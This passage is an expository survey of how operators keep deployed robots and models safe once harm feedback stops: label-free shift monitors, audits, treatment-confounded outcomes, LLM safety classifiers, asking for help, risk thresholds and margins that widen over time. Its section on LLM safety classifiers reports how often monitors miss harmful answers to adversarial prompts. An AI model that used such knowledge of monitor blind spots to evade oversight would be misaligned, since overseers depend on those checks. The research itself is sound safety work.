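A last round of labels protects the operator only while the planner, the racks and the loads stay the same. Some researchers conclude that no margin chosen in advance is enough, and that the operator has to restore part of the lost feedback. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider it critical that high-stakes systems have a supervisor they can ask. Others hope to rely on stand-in signals, which the operator can still observe, in place of harm feedback. Hospitals and banks have tried many such signals, because they often learn whether a prediction was right only months later, or never.

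### What unlabelled data leave open

Suppose the supervisor labelled 1,000 runs before leaving. Of 200 runs past tall stacks, 20 caused damage, and of 800 runs past ordinary stacks, 8 did, so the overall damage rate was 2.8%. A month later, the robot's cameras show that 40% of runs now pass tall stacks. If each kind of stack is as risky as before, the damage rate has risen to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%.

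But perhaps the supplier now sends more fragile goods, which have always tended to come in tall stacks. Tall stacks made up 71% of the damaging runs and 19% of the harmless ones. If those shares haven't changed and tall stacks now make up 40% of all runs, the damage rate must be about 41%. The camera images are the same in both cases.

Statisticians call the change that produced the 4.6% figure "covariate shift" and the change that produced the 41% figure "label shift". *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that a model's accuracy under new conditions can be worked out from old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs only if those data and inputs determine how the new inputs would be labelled. Every method of estimating accuracy without new labels therefore relies on an assumption about the kind of shift, and can fail when a different kind occurs.

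Han, Qu and colleagues (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026) prove a similar result for calibrated thresholds. If a rule uses no new labels and is safe in every world that fits the data, it must be needlessly cautious in some of those worlds, and more unlabelled inputs do not help. They add that the result no longer applies if the operator can justify an assumption linking the old conditions to the new ones.

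### Predicting where the model is wrong

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the first model is on each input. The estimator can be quite inaccurate, as long as it scores most of the badly wrong cases higher than the rest.

They then use further labelled cases to choose two thresholds. One defines which true errors count as high, and the other defines which predicted errors the monitor flags. They pick the pair that catches the largest share of the high errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

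After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases it flags. Suppose it flagged 10% of the labelled runs, made up of 8% with high errors and 2% false flags. If it now flags 16%, it subtracts the 2% of false flags and perhaps 3 percentage points for statistical uncertainty, which leaves 11%. The monitor raises an alarm because 11% is above 9%, the original 8% plus 1 point for uncertainty. The confidence bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check the monitor every day without adding false alarms.

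Subtracting the same 2% assumes that false flags do not become more common after deployment. New tape on the floor might make them more common and cause a false alarm, which the operator would soon discover by opening some cartons. But even if the assumption holds, the monitor will raise no alarm if damage increases only among loads that the estimator does not flag.

In tests on four data sets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. They still flagged 40% to 90% of the high-error cases, and the share of false flags usually stayed below 25% after the data changed. Across several thousand artificial shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so the 83% excludes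 any deterioration too small for the test to detect even with the true errors.

The monitor performed worse on real changes. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on census data from one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the change, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from this monitor is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the classifier is still working well.

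### Disagreement over a batch of cases

SPiDR and UNISafe use disagreement between models to judge single actions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, apply it to whole batches of cases. Their monitor, D3M, works in three steps:

1. They train the network so that its last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input. Sampling from this range produces many variants of the model's predictions.
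2. They draw batches of familiar cases, without labels, and record how often the most dissenting variant differs from the model's own prediction.
3. During use, they repeat the measurement on new batches and raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

If the variant that differs most does so on at most 4 of 20 runs in 90% of familiar batches, an alarm set to trigger above 4 differences will flag a new batch with 7. It will also flag about one familiar batch in ten, so an operator who checks weekly should expect about five false alarms a year.

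The table shows how often D3M detected a harmful change, by number of cases in the batch. Detectron is an earlier monitor that also uses disagreement, but it has to keep the original training data and retrain models during use.

| Data | Monitor | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Photographs of objects | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
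| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue images, new hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between repetitions. With 20 patients, it raised an alarm in 25% of the changed batches, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%, so a single alarm would be weak evidence of a change.

Nguyen and colleagues also used D3M to monitor a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. The model's accuracy hardly changed in the years after its training data ended, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that mixed in other age groups, accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

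The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule linking inputs to correct labels stays the same. A change to taller cartons may satisfy this assumption, but a change to thinner glass in the same cartons does not. Because the inputs would look the same as before the change in glass, D3M would raise alarms no more often than usual.

### Correcting automatic labels with a few true ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the assumptions behind monitors without labels are hard to check. Their own monitor needs at least one true label in every round. An automatic judge, such as a larger model, labels the other cases, and the true labels correct its bias:

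estimated harm = judged rate on unlabelled runs + (true rate − judged rate) on labelled runs

Suppose the judge estimates that 4% of the unopened runs did damage. Among the runs the supervisor opened, the judge estimated 3% and the true figure was 7%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (7% − 3%) = 8%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, provided the supervisor picks the opened runs at random. A poor judge only makes the estimate noisier. The monitor uses earlier rounds to set how much weight the judge's estimates get.

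As in Amoukou and colleagues' method, the monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average harm since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original level of harm plus a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, no matter what the shift is or how bad the judge is.

In the language-model test, a small model answered questions, and each round contained one true label and 15 automatic ones. From round 200, Zhang and colleagues added questions that were too hard for the model. The average error passed the permitted limit at round 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about round 500. A monitor that used only the true labels raised its alarm at about round 530. With the strongest judge, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about round 450.

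In an image-recognition test, the error passed the limit at round 600. With true labels only, the alarm came at about round 800. Adding automatic labels brought it forward to about round 760, but automatic labels alone never triggered it. These tests generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wants a lower chance would have to wait longer for the alarm.

### Opening cartons at random

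The operator can also do without a judge and have somebody open randomly chosen cartons. If a share p of all runs does damage, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

After 300 clean audits, the operator can be 95% confident that the damage rate is below about 1%. This is the same calculation used earlier to test a finished planner before deployment. Used after deployment, it also covers changes in the racks and loads, without assuming what kind of shift occurred. If one of the 300 audits finds damage, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

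The limit applies to the average over the audit period. At three audits a day, 300 audits take 100 days. If the damage rate jumps to 5% on day 90, only the last 30 audits can detect the jump, and there is a 21% chance that none of them finds any damage.

An average can also hide a dangerous type of load. Han and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class and require enough labels from each. Under their rule, an operator who wants to limit damage to 1% for each of five load types, with 95% confidence overall, needs at least 528 audits per type, or 2,640 in total. If one type makes up only 2% of runs, the operator has to seek it out, because random audits would have to cover about 26,400 runs to include 528 of that type.

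Auditors make mistakes too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only the outputs of AI agents do not reliably catch their errors. If the person opening the cartons notices only 70% of the damage, 300 audits that find no damage put the upper bound on the true rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%.

### When treatment hides the outcome

In hospitals, even a complete record of outcomes can mislead. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that warns doctors about sepsis. If a doctor responds to a warning with antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the antibiotics worked or the warning was wrong. Likewise, once a safety filter in the warehouse has replaced an action, nobody finds out whether the original action would have broken anything.

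Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of illness without treatment. Doctors treat them all, which halves the risk. If the model is right, 15 patients fall ill, and the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the untreated risk has since doubled to 60%, 30 patients fall ill, and the outdated model appears accurate.

Feng and colleagues show that a hospital can still detect changes by monitoring only untreated patients, if it compares patients with the same predicted risk. This works if either doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded information, or unrecorded influences on those decisions bias the comparison by a constant amount. On past data about nausea after surgery, their monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a risk calculator that was never retrained, while a regularly retrained one stayed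 accurate.

The more doctors trust the model, the fewer high-risk patients they leave untreated. If they treat 98 of every 100 instead of 50, only 2 untreated patients are left to monitor instead of 50, and a fault takes much longer to detect.

A harmful model can look accurate because of the harm it does. If a model wrongly predicts that some patients will die despite treatment, doctors may withhold the treatment, and the deaths then match the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) warns about such cases and criticises US regulatory principles for focusing mostly on predictive performance. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, conclude that evaluating models that trigger interventions without data on the interventions' effects requires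 strong assumptions or gives only a best case. A hospital could collect such data by withholding some warnings at random, but this could harm the patients concerned.

US regulators are still working on the problem. In September 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for practical ways to detect declining performance, for example from changes in inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). An FDA discussion paper (2026) again raises the question of monitoring, this time for devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. According to Yesil (2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*), the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices without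 a central system for tracking them in use, and has now commissioned monitoring infrastructure. Such infrastructure would need data on treatments as well as outcomes, for the reasons Feng and colleagues give.

### Safety classifiers for language models

Many developers run a classifier alongside a language model to catch harmful answers. Users complain when the classifier blocks a harmless request, but developers rarely hear about the harmful answers it misses, because someone who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report getting one.

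Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold by conformal risk control. The classifier rates how safe the conversation is after each turn, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating falls below the threshold. To limit false alarms, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies the rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues on labelled safe conversations. With 999 conversations and a target of 1%, at most nine may trigger an alarm. Limiting misses the same way requires labelled harmful conversations that resemble those that will occur in use. Where one missed harm would be very serious, Schirmer and colleagues suggest a stricter version, which meets the target for all but a small share of possible calibration sets.

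On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitor caught less than 80% of the harmful ones when it used a general-purpose classifier. On another data set, with a classifier trained for that data, it caught nearly all the harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the target in both cases, so a developer who checks only the false-alarm rate cannot tell a good classifier from a poor one.

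Auditors of a language model have to find very rare events. Suppose one in 1,000 of a million daily conversations is harmful, and a classifier flags 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The 200 misses are spread over about 990,000 unflagged conversations. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has an 82% chance of finding no harm. Reading more of the conversations that narrowly avoided being flagged would probably turn up more misses, but not those that the classifier confidently rated as safe. Developers can estimate the miss rate with less work by testing the classifier on attacks they write themselves, but that estimate holds only for attacks of the same kind.

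### Asking before acting

An audit finds harm after it has happened. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that never observes how safe its actions were but can ask a human mentor what to do before it acts. They measure its performance by how far its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period falls below the mentor's.

They first prove that if the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small groups that the agent never asks about most of them. Knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another, so it has to guess in the groups it hasn't asked about.

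The agent can do much better under two assumptions. One is that similar situations call for similar actions:

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

For example, if the mentor passes a 1.5 m stack at a distance of 0.7 m, that distance must be almost as safe for a 1.6 m stack. The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class.

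The agent asks the mentor what to do at random moments and gives more weight to the policies that match the answers. Before it acts on a policy's suggestion, it checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks. Plaut and colleagues prove that the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero over time.

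This can take an extremely long time. If n numbers describe each situation, then over T steps the added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps with n = 1 give an added risk of 1% and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the figures are 52% and about 720,000 questions. The theorem proves that asking can work in principle, but it gives no useful guarantee for a robot with a camera. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings.

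The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. If the supervisor also can't see that a load is top-heavy, both would break the glass, and the agent would have done no worse than the supervisor.

People also give wrong answers, and asking them takes time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has noticed a failure and can ask a person who is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. With the smallest penalty for asking, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than 82% likely to be right. With six times that penalty, the threshold falls to 24%, and with ten times, the robot should never ask. The paper uses labelled cases to estimate how often the robot is right, so an operator has to collect those cases before the labels stop, or keep updating the estimate from the answers.

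### What to do after an alarm

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), the choice after an incident is to take control, check more closely or let the system carry on, and then to decide when to restore its autonomy. In the warehouse, the monitors' alarms do not show how far the damage distance has moved, so adding a few centimetres to the margin would be a guess. The robot should switch at once to a much wider margin or to its fallback policy while the supervisor measures enough new damage distances to recalibrate.

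Runs without incident at the wide margin don't justify narrowing it, because they provide no information about what would happen at a narrower one. A monitor that raises no alarm doesn't justify it either, since the one tested on census data missed half of the harmful shifts.

Until the alarm sounds, the robot keeps using the old margin. If the supervisor opens one run in 20 at random, the first damaging run they find will be, on average, the 20th to occur. A higher damage rate makes the discovery come sooner but doesn't change that average. In the language-model test by Zhang and colleagues, the model answered about 3,500 questions between the round when its average error passed the limit and the alarm.

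Monitors that track the average since deployment also react more slowly the longer the damage rate has stayed low. Suppose the rate is 1% for 1,000 runs and then jumps to 10%. The average passes 3% only after another 286 runs, about 29 of which do damage. If the jump comes after 10,000 runs instead, it takes another 2,857 runs, about 286 of which do damage. The operator can shorten this delay by restarting the average every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

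*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the view that monitoring should aim to minimise exposure to a faulty model. If the harm is cracked glasses, an operator may accept 20 damaging runs to learn that conditions have changed. If a single violation could bring a rack down on a worker, audits would come too late. The operator would then need either a wide enough margin from the first day or a signal that comes before the harm, such as the robot stopping to ask about an unfamiliar load.

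## How much slack to keep, and what it costs

The width of a margin fixed on the first day depends on how bad the harm would be compared with what the robot gains by acting. Suppose a pass brings a benefit b if it goes well and a harm h if it does damage, while staying put brings neither. If the chance of damage is p, acting pays on average only if

(1 − p) · b > p · h, which is the same as p < b / (b + h)

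With b = 1 and h = 999, the limit is 0.1%. If the errors of the learned boundary follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, staying below this limit requires a margin of 0.31 m, compared with 0.23 m for a 1% limit.

At the limit of a 0.1% chance of damage per pass, the robot only breaks even. In 10,000 passes, about ten do damage and lose 9,990 in total, while the other 9,990 passes gain 1 each. The rule sets the maximum risk for any single pass, and the average risk should be well below it.

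Doctors use the same rule when they have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The paper adds a weight for how much the patient minds the treatment's harms. In the warehouse, the owner of the glass may mind a breakage twice as much as the operator does, which raises h to 1,998 and halves the limit to 0.05%.

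*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a third option, testing first. Suppose inspecting a planned pass carries a loss of 0.1 and the supervisor always recognises a dangerous one. Inspecting is then better than either driving unchecked or staying put whenever the chance of damage is between about 0.01% and 90%. Once the supervisor leaves, the robot has to stay put wherever that chance exceeds 0.1%.

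The chance p also has to include the chance that the model is wrong. If the operator thinks there is a 1% probability that damage begins at 0.7 m everywhere, a pass at 0.6 m carries at least a 1% risk, ten times the limit.

### Ten thousand decisions

Adding up benefits and harms makes sense for glasses, which the operator can replace. If one accident could kill a worker, the operator may care more about the chance of any accident during the robot's whole service. With a 0.1% risk per pass, that chance is 99.995% over 10,000 passes. Keeping it at 1% limits the risk of each pass to

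1 − 0.99^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. Under the benefit-harm rule, this is the limit for someone who considers an accident a million times as bad as a successful pass is good.

The calculation treats the passes as independent. If they share errors, one in a million per pass may be stricter than necessary, but it is still enough, because the chance of at least one accident can't exceed the sum of the chances for each pass.

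At one in a million, the assumed shape of the errors matters far more than before. The Gaussian margin grows from 0.31 m to 0.48 m, while the margin from Cantelli's inequality grows from 3.2 m to 100 m. Calibration doesn't require assuming a shape, but it requires at least 999,999 labelled cases. At 20 opened runs a day, collecting them would take 50,000 working days, or about 200 years.

With fewer cases, the conformal margin is infinite, as Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, point out. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives the same limit. Pasche and colleagues instead extrapolate from the largest errors in the data. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for the tail beyond a high threshold u, and read off the margin for the required rate α:

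margin = u + (s / ξ) · [ (share of errors above u / α)^ξ − 1 ]

The scale of the tail is s, and its shape is ξ. Suppose about 20 of the supervisor's 199 errors, or 10%, exceed 0.15 m, and s is 0.03 m. For a one-in-a-million chance that an error exceeds the margin, the margin is 0.29 m if ξ is −0.2, 0.50 m if ξ is close to zero, and 1.50 m if ξ is 0.2. With only 20 errors above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, so the labels give little basis for choosing among these margins.

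Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by setting the margin at the upper end of its confidence interval. In forecasts of river flow, their method improved on ordinary calibration, whose intervals were either infinite or too narrow. The extrapolation still requires future errors to come from the same tail, so small braking errors on a dry floor give no information about braking after an oil spill.

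### Four margins for one braking robot

Many robots simply keep a fixed distance. The household robot in *AnyUser* (2026) drives at 0.3 m/s and checks for obstacles 0.30 m ahead. Its designers started from the stopping distance:

v² / (2 · braking) + v · delay + sensor error

With braking of 0.6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 s and a sensor error of 0.1 m, the terms add up to 0.205 m, although the paper gives a total of about 0.25 m. The designers chose 0.30 m to allow for different robots and floors. That distance is enough if a slippery floor halves the braking, which raises the total to 0.28 m, but not if it cuts the braking to a third, which raises the total to 0.36 m.

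An invented example of a warehouse robot shows how the four approaches would set such a margin. The robot's model predicts how far the robot travels while braking, and the margin has to cover the error in that prediction.

With an error bound, the engineer assumes that the prediction is off by at most 0.05 m per step. Braking takes ten steps, so the margin is 0.5 m on any floor. With an ensemble, the margin is twice the standard deviation of the models' predictions. The standard deviation is 0.08 m on a dry floor and 0.30 m on a wet one, so the margins are 0.16 m and 0.60 m. With a familiarity threshold, the robot drives with a margin of 0.16 m until the standard deviation exceeds 0.25 m, and then the fallback policy takes over. With calibration, the margin is 0.19 m, which covered 95% of the errors in test runs on a dry floor.

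Now suppose water makes the robot slide 0.045 m further at each step than the model predicts, or 0.45 m in total:

| Approach | Dry floor | Wet floor, registered by the sensors | Wet floor, not registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | 0.50 m | 0.50 m, enough | 0.50 m, enough |
| Ensemble | 0.16 m | 0.60 m, enough | 0.16 m, too thin |
| Familiarity threshold | 0.16 m | fallback takes over | 0.16 m, too thin |
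| Calibration on dry runs | 0.19 m | 0.19 m, too thin | 0.19 m, too thin |

The error bound works in both cases, but only because 0.045 m is less than 0.05 m. If spilt soap adds 0.07 m per step, the robot slides 0.7 m too far, and no margin in the table is enough. The bound also takes up 0.31 m more space than calibration on every dry day.

Calibration produces a single margin for all floors, so it fails on wet ones even when the sensors register the water. The operator can fix this by dividing each calibration error by the ensemble's standard deviation before ranking. The margin becomes 0.19 / 0.08, or about 2.4 standard deviations, which is still 0.19 m on a dry floor but 0.71 m on a wet one. The guarantee covers only dry floors, but the margin now widens when the models' predictions differ more. If the sensors miss the water, the supervisor has to include wet floors in the calibration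 runs, or the engineer has to allow for them in the bound.

We can realistically expect a robot to detect a slippery floor, though perhaps not in time. Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) note in *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* that robots rarely have information about a floor's friction beforehand, and that cleaning or contamination can change it. They drove a wheeled robot back and forth on five indoor surfaces and compared its wheel speed with its body speed. The body lagged behind the wheels most on soap and least on carpet. A classifier using this mismatch identified the surface with 97.1% balanced accuracy. But the body speed came partly from a motion-capture system, which a warehouse would rarely have, and the robot had to slip to produce the signal. The warehouse robot would therefore need to test the floor by braking briefly before it enters an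 aisle.

Software can also detect a hazard but respond too weakly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, restricted where and when they drive.

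The approaches also differ in what the operator has to supply before the labels stop:

| Approach | Data needed | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven error bound | Evidence for a limit on the error | No violations while errors stay within the limit | A larger error than the engineer assumed |
| Pessimistic cost estimate | Several different models, and labels to set the weight | Cost within the limit if the penalty covers the true error | An error that all the models share |
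| Familiarity threshold | Recorded familiar runs, and labelled failures | A limit on false alarms | Danger that looks familiar, or an unsafe fallback |
| Calibration | At least 1/α − 1 labelled cases | A violation rate of at most α on average | Changed conditions, or a planner that seeks out the model's errors |

### What caution costs

A wide safety margin often leaves the task unfinished. UNISafe left up to 28% of its block-pulling runs incomplete, and every filter in the CarGoal test of Adaptive Conformal Filtering reduced the number of completed goals by about 80% or more. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), one method reduced measured harm by 88% in a simulated task in which a car must press buttons, but it failed to solve the task.

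Giving up on the task doesn't guarantee safety either. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that several standard methods became safer on hard tasks, but this often left them with very low, mostly negative rewards. None of the methods tested, cautious or not, came close to perfect safety on those tasks.

Moderate caution can improve performance when a violation also spoils the task. Prinster and colleagues, for example, found that a loose risk limit kept their model from wasting attempts on infeasible designs. Suppose a robot delivers ten pallets an hour without a margin but damages two of them. With a moderate margin, it delivers nine an hour and damages one in 50, so the number of sound pallets rises from 8 to 8.8 an hour. With a very wide margin, it delivers only six. An operator who can't see the damage would count ten, nine and six, and conclude that any margin slows the work down.

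Staying put can also do harm. If it costs c on average, acting is worthwhile as long as

p < (b + c) / (b + h)

With b = 1, h = 999 and c = 9, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Robotaxis show that c can be large. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency responders in a disaster. In March 2026, a robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, as Waymo and emergency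 officials confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

After the power cut, Waymo began to change the confirmation checks so that its cars would drive more decisively. That may well be right, but the backlog shows only the delay the checks caused, not how many of them prevented a mistake. An operator without harm feedback always has this problem, because staff can count late pallets but not broken glasses. Nearly all the visible evidence favours a thinner margin, so the operator should decide beforehand what evidence would justify one.

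Staff may also switch off a filter that gets in their way. Suppose a strict filter cuts the damage rate from 5% to 1%, but staff disable it for 30% of runs. The overall rate is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%. A milder filter with a damage rate of 2% does less harm if staff leave it on. The operator can detect this problem without reports of harm, because the software can log every time someone disables the filter.

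### When the fallback is unsafe

A filter protects only as well as its fallback policy. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, some by blocking ambulances and firefighters and others by driving into emergency scenes. For the cars that block the way, stopping is part of the problem. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes the view that a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify for the level of automation that requires no human backup.

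If the warehouse robot's fallback is to brake hard, the fallback is least reliable on the wet floor that triggers it. A better fallback would slow the robot before it reaches the wet patch, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. The supervisor should therefore test the fallback in the conditions where it will take over, and label those runs too.

The benefit-harm rule can include the fallback's own risk. If the fallback has a 0.5% chance of causing the same damage, c is about 5 and the risk limit for the proposed action rises to 0.6%. A filter that still intervened at 0.1% would replace many actions with a more dangerous fallback.

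### Starting from a cautious policy

A cautious policy sacrifices less performance if the robot can learn to improve on it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts with a conservative policy, the prior, which it assumes is safe. SOOPER lets a new policy control the robot as long as the prior could still keep the run within its cost limit. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the prior takes over after that action. If the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12 and the estimate is 10, the total is 22 and the new policy may continue. If the cost so far rises to 16 with the same estimate, the total is 26 and the prior takes over.

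The new policy trains in a learned model of the world, where each run ends as soon as the prior would take over. The policy then receives only a low estimate of the reward the prior would still have earned. This teaches it to avoid handovers when it can safely do better alone, and in tests they became rarer over time.

On a real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout learning, on average over five repetitions. In a simulated navigation task, it reached equally good final performance from three priors with different levels of caution, so starting too cautiously may do little to reduce final performance. When Wendl and colleagues varied the weight on uncertainty, more pessimism made safety steadier but lowered performance. With a simple braking rule as the fallback, the robot stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than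 with a trained prior.

SOOPER can't continue this way without harm feedback, because it tracks the actual harm in every run. The operator could let SOOPER learn while the supervisor is still opening cartons. Once the supervisor stops, the operator would have to freeze the policy and use pessimistic predictions in place of the missing harm measurements.

### Margins that widen with time

Even a frozen policy can become unsafe as the robot and the warehouse change. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) notes that earlier safe optimization methods assume that safe decisions stay safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a bound on how much safety can change in one time step. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, widens the uncertainty about every setting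 by that amount at each step, then uses a new safety measurement to narrow it again. The algorithm stops if no setting still qualifies as safe.

Without new measurements, only the widening remains. Suppose the margin is 0.19 m at the last check, and tyre wear can lengthen the braking distance by at most 1 cm a week. After t weeks, the robot needs a margin of

0.19 m + 0.01 m · t

If the aisle leaves room for 0.5 m, the robot has to stop after 31 weeks unless someone checks it again. This gives the margin an expiry date that the operator can justify with a known rate of wear.

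Sudden changes need a different calculation. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each week that a new supplier or floor coating makes half of all passes harmful. After eight weeks, the chance that this has happened is about 4%, which adds about 2 percentage points to the expected damage rate. If the operator can accept no more than that, the calibration is valid for only eight weeks, even if nothing seems to have changed. Widening the margin gradually would help little, because the whole change can happen on the first day.

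The alternative is to widen the margin only when something visible changes. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the limit on predicted harm when a measured change ratio ρ exceeds 1:

new limit = old limit − λ · (ρ − 1)

With λ = 0.05, a ratio of 1.6 lowers the limit from 0.10 to 0.07. The paper's guarantee depends on how good the harm estimate is. The *TVSafeOpt* paper objects that triggers may also miss changes. A trigger can therefore move the expiry date earlier, but the lack of one is no reason to postpone it.

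A widening margin also shows the operator when another check is worth its price. If a check costs C, each centimetre of extra margin costs s per week, and the margin has to grow by r centimetres a week, the cheapest interval between checks is

√(2C / (s · r)) weeks

With C = 800, s = 10 and r = 1, the supervisor should come back about every 13 weeks. If a visit costs four times as much, the interval doubles to about 25 weeks, which is still within the 31 weeks the aisle allows.
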